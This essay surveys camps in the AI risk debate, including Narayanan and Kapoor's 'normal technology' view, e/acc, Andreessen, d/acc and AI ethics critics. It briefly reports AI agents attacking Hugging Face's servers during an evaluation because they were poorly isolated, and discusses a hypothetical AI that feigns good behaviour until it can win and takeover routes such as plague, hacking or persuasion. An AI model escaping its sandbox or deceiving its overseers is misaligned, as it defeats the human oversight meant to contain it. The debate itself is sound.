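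The view that AI is a normal technology has three parts. The first is a description of present AI as a tool that people control. The second is a prediction that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future and will transform the economy over decades. The third is a prescription to treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. A moderate alignment researcher could accept the description but reject the prediction and the prescription.

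Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. Someone could therefore agree that the median future is normal and still see a 20% chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't give such a figure because they think P(doom) estimates have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor an exact model. This is a fair objection to the estimates, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

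### Four stages with different speeds

The prediction of slow change depends on dividing "AI progress" into four stages:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision of a person or organization to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and people reorganize their work around it.

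A sudden breakthrough in methods may change little at first, because each later stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners found that electric power alone didn't save them much. The gains came after they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently and giving workers more autonomy.

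Products take a long time to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data. But this has taken more than two decades, because developers can't let a car learn from thousands of crashes. Many organizations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI may have to learn each workplace separately.

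Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts based on test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recall, which language models are good at. An AI that could draft legal arguments would matter much more, but that ability is much harder to test because there is no single right answer. They also give little weight to how quickly people took up chatbots, because trying a free chatbot takes far less commitment than buying a computer did.

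### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" confuses the debate. They argue that nobody can place humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters for safety is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and think there is no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people working with it.

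Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of losing control into two steps: more capable AI systems gain more power, and then powerful systems act against human interests. Yudkowsky has little hope of preventing the first step, so in his view keeping control depends entirely on alignment, which is meant to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first step, accepting that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely but arguing that people can decide how much power to give AI systems.

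"AI as Normal Technology" concedes that a person adds almost nothing to a chess program, so its argument holds only if most important tasks are unlike chess. The paper predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. It doesn't count experiments in which an AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. That exclusion is reasonable, but it makes the prediction about persuasion hard to test, since it would be unethical to try to persuade volunteers to do themselves serious harm.

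Question 1, whether AI far above human ability will arrive within about two decades, therefore fits this camp's views poorly. Its members can expect AI to become extraordinarily capable and still answer no, because they compare it with people who also use AI.

### Control through engineering and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extreme ways of controlling AI. One is to let a well-aligned model make safety decisions itself. The other is to have a person approve every action, which is so slow that the person ends up approving actions without checking them. They prefer the many methods in between. Auditors can test a system before release. Monitoring software can call in a person when something unusual happens, and a circuit breaker can stop the system automatically. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a program can access only what its task requires. Narayanan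 and Kapoor expect human work to consist increasingly of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will drive much of the work of keeping AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They think regulation should do the rest. They also expect organizations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Their own essay contains a counterexample. New York City released a chatbot for businesses, evidently without enough testing, and it told them to break the law.

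The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies more than their view of where the danger arises. They argue that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an evaluation, before any customer was involved. LeCun's diagnosis was that OpenAI hadn't properly isolated the agents, and isolation is the kind of ordinary security engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

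### Five kinds of risk

People who see AI as a normal technology would treat AI accidents like accidents in any other industry. They would make developers and deployers responsible, and add safety rules where the market gives either group too little reason to be careful.

An arms race could weaken companies' incentive to deploy AI safely, because careful companies might lose to careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem with known solutions. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its license and Uber sold its self-driving unit. The outcome was worse for social media, because harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries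 will race to deploy unsafe AI, since a country's accidents mostly hurt its own people. But "AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI, where a race between countries seems most likely.

On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build a model that refuses all harmful requests, because harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. They conclude that the main defenses have to be outside the model, in spam filters, safer browsers and staff training. They would rather screen orders for the materials used to make biological weapons than rely on a chatbot's refusals. They also want defenders to have powerful AI so that they can find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

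Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the five risks. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but better measurements later ruled this out. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement we could make today would show that it won't happen. They also think an AI that takes its orders too literally will fail early. For example, a robot that steals paperclips because somebody asked it to get some quickly will soon be sent back to be fixed.

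That answers the crude version of the argument for doom, but the pessimists worry about an AI that understands exactly what people want and behaves well until it can win. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AIs to catch it. The pessimists doubt that those methods would work on an AI much better at deception than its inspectors, and the essay offers little evidence on that point.

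Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about systemic risks, including discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. These risks arise when people and organizations use AI to pursue their own interests, even if the AI doesn't malfunction. So they answer yes to question 4, on putting present harms first, although they mean harms that could become much larger as AI spreads.

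### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning able to absorb a shock and recover, than pursue nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation includes licenses for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits can't last, because knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and the cost of building it keeps falling. Soares's plan to monitor chips might restrict the training of leading models, but it would do less to restrict models that match last year's leaders at a fraction of the price.

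They also think that restricting AI creates new dangers. If only a few companies may build advanced AI, thousands of products will depend on the same few models and share their flaws, just as Windows computers shared the flaws that let worms spread among them in the 2000s. They object on moral grounds too, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

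Many of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help however AI develops. These include whistleblower protections, early warning systems, mandatory incident reports and more technical experts in government. But the two also favor open model releases and more competition, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice is hard to follow for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

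"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a compromise is unlikely to reconcile defense against a superintelligence with defense against people who misuse AI, because the first would concentrate control over AI and the second would spread it out. The paper describes its position as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and reading of the evidence reinforce one another.

### Other kinds of technical skepticism

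This view is separate from doubts about the technology itself, though people often confuse the two. LeCun doubts that language models will ever lead to human-level intelligence, and wants systems that learn how the physical world works. Even if he is right about language models, somebody could build the system he wants in five years, and it might then spread quickly or slowly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, doubts that language models can be made reliable. But unreliable software can spread fast if its mistakes do little harm or if the harm falls on somebody other than the buyer.

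The argument about diffusion doesn't depend on either claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that anyone who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood the view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model wouldn't refute it.

Narayanan shares Marcus's interest in reliability, but treats it as one obstacle among several and hopes it will improve. In a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he asked the audience to consider an AI agent that is right 70% of the time. It might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, so a company can hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which makes it useless for unsupervised work. Both kinds of agent get the same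 score on standard tests. His team measured this kind of consistency and three other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

### AI researchers and general workers

The most serious objection to this view is that AI might remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Unlike electricity, which couldn't redesign the factories that used it, an AI able to do any office job could read a company's files, question its staff and reorganize the work itself. A new firm run mostly by such AIs would have no existing routines to change. AI research looks even easier to transform, because AI companies can use their own inventions the same day without persuading any customer.

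*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related doubt about comparing AI with earlier technologies. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, but it isn't clear what work they would move to if machines replaced brain power as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in their 2025 essay that even if AI sped up the invention of new methods without limit, the other three stages would remain. They expected AI's share of the research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which AI begins to improve itself, because developers already rely heavily on AI. They also argued that whatever AI automates becomes cheap, and that people move on to work it can't yet do.

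In the keynote, Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but thought people expected too much to follow from it. Recursive self-improvement might mean a program that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, which is an old technique, or it might mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expected the near-term version to improve things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and to do much less for creativity. He also thought self-improvement in a laboratory would not automatically produce humanlike AI, AI that can do most jobs, or superintelligence. Developing a medical treatment, for example, often takes clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years.

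His evidence about general workers comes from software engineering, which adopted AI early. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands and takes responsibility for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast.

This explains well why coding agents haven't replaced the staff of software companies. It doesn't fully answer the objection, which concerns an AI that could also make the decisions and do most of the delivery. Clinical trials are a better example for Narayanan, because five-year survival takes five years to observe, however intelligent the doctor. But such delays protect people only from changes that have to wait for permission or evidence.

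### The revisions of 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson raised this problem in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted the argument about slow effects on jobs but was much more worried about hacking and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They said that their case on misuse had always rested on the balance between attackers and defenders, and that attackers can do damage without waiting for organizations to adopt AI.

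Slow diffusion may make misuse more dangerous, because a criminal can start using a new model immediately, while a hospital may need a year to buy the defensive version and train its staff. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that AI might again upset the balance between attack and defense. In 2025 they had written that automated tools for finding security flaws tend to favor defenders.

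They also conceded that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But because open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, they think a delay is useful mainly if people use it to build resilience. They want expert teams that use AI to test the defenses of hospitals and small businesses, rewards for people who report security flaws, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

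Proponents of this view oppose what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it targets undemonstrated harms, burdens people who didn't cause those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and that encryption later made online banking possible.

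Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is weakest where it relies on government. Legislators must fund resilience measures and many agencies must cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government isn't known for being good at this. Someone could prefer resilience and still support restrictions, expecting the resilience measures to arrive too late.

The latest restatement came in November 2026, after the incidents and pauses of the summer and autumn. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They now say explicitly that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organizations will set the pace of change more than capabilities will. They want resilience to become central to managing risk.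 Alignment is one part of their "broad portfolio of defenses".

They also offer a typology based on how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They say that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the potential seriously, and that these critics concentrate on slowing AI down. Others take only the obstacles seriously and defend existing professions and institutions against change. STABL, their own group, takes both seriously. The typology presents its creators' group as the sensible one, as Reid Hoffman's does with the bloomers.

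The word "normal" still draws objections. Mounk told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity feels pretty abnormal even if it takes decades. Audrey Watters, who writes critically about technology in education, raises a different objection in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Watters recalls that the two authors' previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, and regards "normal" as a very different kind of rhetoric.

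Narayanan's "unless and until" makes the view easier to defend but also harder to refute. Gradual change would confirm the framework, while a sudden transformation by AI would only mean that the framework had stopped applying. Pessimists face a similar complaint when they treat an AI's good behavior as deception. To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to detect such a discontinuity in advance. They have also published a joint statement of common ground with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI automating its own development and soon becoming superintelligent.

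Their test gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and an open-ended research problem that human researchers have worked on but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer and people who have thought about the problem for months can judge the result. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' first papers. Amodei, by contrast, says that AI has already made progress drastically faster by helping to build its successors. Both could be right if the agents mostly speed up engineering while people still choose the ideas. STABL plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

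## Accelerationists, from e/acc to defensive acceleration

Accelerationists dislike restrictions on AI as much as the normal-technology skeptics do, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think AI could transform the world fast and that people should let it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think society will absorb AI slowly whatever the laboratories invent.

People called accelerationists make four quite different arguments. Guillaume Verdon, who started effective accelerationism (e/acc), argues from physics and from the view that growth is good in itself. Marc Andreessen points to the record of free markets, and the American "tech right" points to rivalry with China. Vitalik Buterin wants to speed up technologies that favor defense, and has suggested how the world could switch off most of its AI chips for a year or two.

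### e/acc and the "will of the universe"

Verdon, a physicist, announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Some of his peers liked it, and several asked what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who later interviewed Verdon, describes e/acc as a cultural counterforce to "degrowth" and doomers. It spread largely through memes, but Verdon and another pseudonymous writer also set out a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022).

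The theory begins with "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with an outside source of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, living things replicate because more of them can use more energy, and intelligence helps them find it. They describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that steers resources to the useful ones. They credit this view of capitalism to Nick Land, the philosopher behind an older accelerationism. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilization grow.

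The physics supports less than they claim. The main theorem they rely on compares a process with the same process running backwards. If the process produces an amount of entropy *σ*, in suitable units, then

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^*σ*.

With *σ* = 10, the process is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse. This asymmetry is why broken eggs don't reassemble. But the formula doesn't compare two different futures, such as one with more AI and one with less, so it can't show by itself that the one using more energy is more likely.

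Even if the universe favors what e/acc supporters want, that doesn't make it good. A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. To get from what tends to happen to what people should do, e/acc needs another premise. One candidate is that whatever physics favors is good, but that would justify the doctor's refusal, as well as starting a forest fire. The other is that more intelligence and more civilization are good in themselves. Many people could accept that, but then the argument no longer needs thermodynamics. Critics report that some supporters answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose, but if the outcome is certain, helping is equally pointless.

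Verdon and bayeslord's better argument is against central control. They argue that regulators see only part of a complicated economy and understand it through simple models, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy affects everything below. Markets, by contrast, try many things at once. The two cite Fisher's theorem in biology, under which natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. For most products this is a good reason to let people experiment. But selection works by letting failures die out, so it needs survivors, and the pessimists fear a failure that leaves none. More variety among AI developers could make that failure more likely.

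e/acc also differs from most pro-technology thinking in having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. He thinks consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars, and that our attachment to the human form will one day look like the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. Defenders point out that none of this amounts to wanting an AI to kill everyone, and Verdon doesn't expect one to. His confidence depends on a claim that conscious minds will outcompete "zombies", meaning intelligent systems that experience nothing. He and bayeslord offer no evidence for it. If they are wrong, the growth they want could fill the universe with machines that feel nothing, which would be a disaster even by e/acc's own standards.

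### Andreessen's case for markets

Andreessen listed Beff Jezos and Land among his "patron saints", but his own argument is much more conventional. He made it in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* in June and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October.

The June essay treats fear of AI as a moral panic, like earlier ones over electric lighting and cars. Andreessen divides the people calling for rules into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms taken from Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. His bootleggers include AI companies that want regulation to keep out competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but the Baptists could still be right whatever the bootleggers' motives. Andreessen also profits from the growth of AI companies, as an investor in them.

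AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him as calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals fight for survival because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. His argument answers the fear of a Terminator-like AI but not Yudkowsky's concern, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival instinct. Andreessen also can't use continued human control of AI as a premise, because that is what he and Yudkowsky disagree about.

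Andreessen (2023) names three sources of growth in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can drive growth forever, because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He also argues that markets direct technology better than planners do, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1.

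Nordhaus's figure describes who gets the benefits, so it doesn't settle the dispute over AI, which is about who bears the harm. A company can lose at most what it owns, so if its product might cause a catastrophe that costs everyone else a thousand times more, the market gives it little reason to consider the extra loss. Andreessen also claims that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The principle implies that people will always have something worth trading, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on what they earn.

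Andreessen's most quoted claim is that slowing AI causes deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Advocates of a pause should count the deaths from delay, which are real, but these have to be weighed against the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year in a world of roughly 8 billion, or 0.75%. Even if advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen can reject that trade only because he thinks the chance of extinction is about zero, so his conclusion depends on the category error.

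Unlike Verdon, Andreessen doesn't welcome successors to humanity. He calls the combination of markets and technology perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is", says that "all the machines work for us", and would like the human population to reach 50 billion. He doesn't seem to have softened his views since. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, reissued a discussion of the manifesto on January 1, 2026, under the heading "Perennial" (Horowitz and Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*).

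### The race with China

According to Texas Public Radio, the tech right shares e/acc's enthusiasm but is more nationalistic. It argues that AI will decide which country leads the world, that China is close behind, and that regulation would slow the United States without slowing China. David Sacks is its best-known political figure, and his views remain influential in the Trump administration. After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, the Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a post and said the country would remain "AI DOMINANT".

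This argument is stronger than Andreessen's in one respect, because it doesn't require AI to be safe. Someone who takes the risks very seriously could still prefer that Americans build the technology before an authoritarian government does. Amodei holds a version of this view.

The weak point is the size of the effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is unclear. That is convincing for laws that require companies to test models and publish safety plans, but less convincing for the stronger measures people proposed in late 2026. If China is only a few months behind, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants before companies use a new model to build the next one would use up a good part of the lead.

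The race argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If nobody can control it, building it first is no advantage. Even if the argument is sound, it only supports staying ahead, which the United States could also do by denying China advanced chips. Hostility to China doesn't by itself make someone an accelerationist. Steve Bannon, for example, wants to cut China off completely and slow AI down at home.

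Buterin's longer-term objection is that enthusiasm for American military technology requires believing that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, investors and executives who favor light regulation launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) traces the strategy to the cryptocurrency industry: raise a huge sum, punish opponents and support friends in both parties. The group raised $125 million in its first few months. Its main donors were Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna.

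The group says it wants a national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. That position allows for some regulation, but a weak national law that overrode the states could leave companies with fewer obligations than they have now.

Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. The network spent $8 million against him. Public First, a rival group funded by Amodei and other safety advocates, spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost his primary in June 2026. The network also lost future donations because of the campaign. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

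In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported (85%) won, compared with 10 of 17 (59%) for Public First (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). These percentages are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. The candidates it supported also did not always agree with its donors. After it spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, he came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

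The group may not need many committed allies, though, because accelerationists mostly want Congress to do less, and stopping a bill is much easier than passing one. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Why the balance of attack and defense matters

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023. The 10,000-word essay was a response to Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade would do great harm. But he thinks its direction matters as much as its speed. Two successes needed more than the profit motive. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar power became cheap partly because people worried about the climate and paid for research.

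He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He takes the risk of extinction seriously, and he would not be satisfied with survival if a superintelligence kept people as pets.

His alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Its central idea is that some technologies help attackers and others help defenders, and that the balance between them affects politics as well as safety. Small communities can look after themselves where defense is easy, and Buterin gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. Where attack is easy, people either fight constantly or accept a strong protector, who may never give up power. Good defenses also reduce the need for coercion. A country that can make a vaccine within weeks has less reason to lock people in their homes, and the police have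 less reason to spy on everybody if computers are hard to hack.

AI could upset this balance by turning a small lead into an enormous one. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when every AI grows exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but when growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Suppose two AIs start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its capability. After 0.9 units of time they have reached 110 and 10, so the leader has gone from being 10% more capable to 11 times as capable.

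He wants to speed up four kinds of defense:

- physical defense, such as infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail
- biological defense, including air filters, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that hospitals anywhere can make
- cyber defense, such as secure chips and mathematical proofs that software does what it should
- information defense, such as Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve of them

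The last three match the ways he thinks an AI might take over: releasing a plague, hacking our computers or talking us into it.

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months because 60% of people wear masks when a pocket air tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. If those people stopped catching and spreading the disease entirely, transmission would fall by 60%. That would shrink the outbreak only if each infected person would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 others. As Buterin argues, the scenario therefore depends heavily on the air filters that are already running before anybody puts on a mask.

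Some technologies are harder to classify than the list suggests. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender. Buterin admits that some cases are unclear, but thinks they don't invalidate the idea of defense any more than borderline cases invalidate the idea of freedom. A more serious objection is that people had years to notice and repair the damage in his environmental examples, whereas the pessimists think we would get only one chance with a superintelligence.

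### Liability and a worldwide pause button

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They told him d/acc would be fine if we had half a century, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, they argued, speeding up the good technologies isn't enough, and somebody has to slow down the dangerous ones. His 2025 essay is largely an answer to this argument.

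He is wary of rules that fit only today's technology. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run, but the bill's threshold was also based on training costs, so the comparison is fair. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

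He therefore prefers legal liability, which works whatever the technology looks like. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, and holding them responsible encourages companies to build instruction-following tools rather than independent agents. Many users couldn't pay for a disaster, so he would also make the companies that build and offer AI liable. His most unusual suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. If OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's servers to cause a catastrophe in July 2026, Hugging Face could have been liable for its weak security. This would give every owner of a server or laboratory a reason to care about defense. But liability doesn't deter people who expect no court to exist after a catastrophe, and no company can pay for billions of deaths.

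If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. New industrial AI chips, but not ordinary laptops, would contain a component that lets them run only if three international bodies, at least one without military ties, all sign an approval every week. The same signatures would authorize every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt an army.

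A 90% to 99% cut in computing power is a 10- to 100-fold reduction, as Buterin claims. The timing is harder because existing chips don't have the component. If the world's stock of AI chips tripled every year and the old ones stayed in use, the new ones would make up 90% of the total after just over two years and 99% after just over four. A government that expects superintelligence in five years would have to start almost immediately.

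The three bodies would also have to be extremely reliable. If each had a 99% chance of signing on time each week, the chance of getting through a year without an accidental shutdown would be about 21% (0.99¹⁵⁶). At 99.99%, it would be about 98%.

Buterin calls both measures temporary. He expects laptops to be able to do whatever supercomputers could do five years earlier, and wants to use that time to build defenses. The gap may be longer than five years. If training a leading model takes 100,000 advanced chips, doing it on one chip five years later would require a tenfold gain in efficiency every year.

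He has kept adding to d/acc. In 2026 he suggested that language models could help Ethereum users check code themselves and make decentralized decision-making practical on a large scale.

### Where the four positions differ

| Position | Existential risk | Regulation | Open models | AI replacing humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | Dismisses the alarm | Opposes it, because it reduces variety | Its case for variety favors them | Acceptable if conscious intelligence keeps growing |
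| Andreessen | A category error | Opposes restrictions and trusts markets | Favors them | Won't happen, because machines serve people |
| Tech right | Plays it down and fears losing to China more | Wants one light national framework | Mixed | Says little about it |
| d/acc | Serious | Liability first, then a computing cut if necessary | Favors openness, but accepts rules for the most powerful models | Bad, and people should gradually merge with AI instead |

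The tech right has mixed views on open models because these models help American technology spread but are also available to China. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped to write, encouraged open models, while Brockman's company, OpenAI, keeps its best models closed.

Buterin is a strange member of this camp because his view of the risk is close to that of the moderate alignment researchers, and his pause would be much more drastic than anything Amodei has asked for. Nielsen (2023) praised him in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* for combining ideas that people usually treat as opposed. But the more successful open models are, the less his pause would achieve, because models that people have already downloaded could keep running on the laptops it leaves alone.

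## AI ethics critics

AI ethics critics ask who gains from AI and who pays for it. Like Buterin, they worry about concentrated power, but they are mainly concerned with companies that already have it. Their package has four main claims:

- AI already does serious harm, mostly to people with little power.
- The harm comes from decisions by companies and other institutions.
- Claims that superintelligence is close are hype.
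- Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm, and it flatters the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are.

People can accept some of the four claims without accepting the others. Bernie Sanders calls AI a tool of "oligarchs", which fits the first two, but he takes superintelligence seriously enough to want it banned.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the camp's best-known paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. The paper appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. The largest model they listed, Switch-C, had about 4,600 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as BERT, which Google had released just over two years earlier.

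Bender and colleagues began with the environmental harm. Earlier researchers had estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person causes in 57 years. That was an extreme case, because it included an automated search through possible network designs. A single training run of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. But Bender and colleagues cared as much about who was harmed as about the size of the harm. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of language models for English when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, their language.

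Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge dataset isn't necessarily representative. Young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of the internet, and the methods developers use to collect and filter web pages narrow the range of views further. A model trained on this text absorbs its racism and sexism and produces more such text, which developers may collect to train the next model. Automated tests catch only some of this, and one widely used tool for detecting abusive language gave sentences higher "toxicity" scores when they mentioned marginalized groups. Bender and colleagues therefore wanted developers to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they could document.

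Later evidence partly supports them. In Prospect, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman describes a Washington Post analysis of a dataset that Google and Meta had used to train models. Filtering had reduced the notoriously toxic forum 4chan to a tiny fraction of the text. But the leading sources included Wikipedia and large American and British newspapers, so the bias towards rich countries remained.

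In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues argued that training a language model to predict words from the words around them gives it access to the form of language but not its meaning. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". People read meaning into the output, and its fluency makes errors hard to notice. In one case the paper cites, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

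The claim about understanding has held up less well than the rest of the paper. Developers now also train models by trial and reward, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It is hard to see how a system could do that by haphazardly stitching words together. A defender can reply that finding flaws doesn't prove understanding, but then the claim is little use for predicting what a model can do. The arguments about harm don't depend on the claim, since a hiring program that marks down women does the same damage whether or not it understands their applications.

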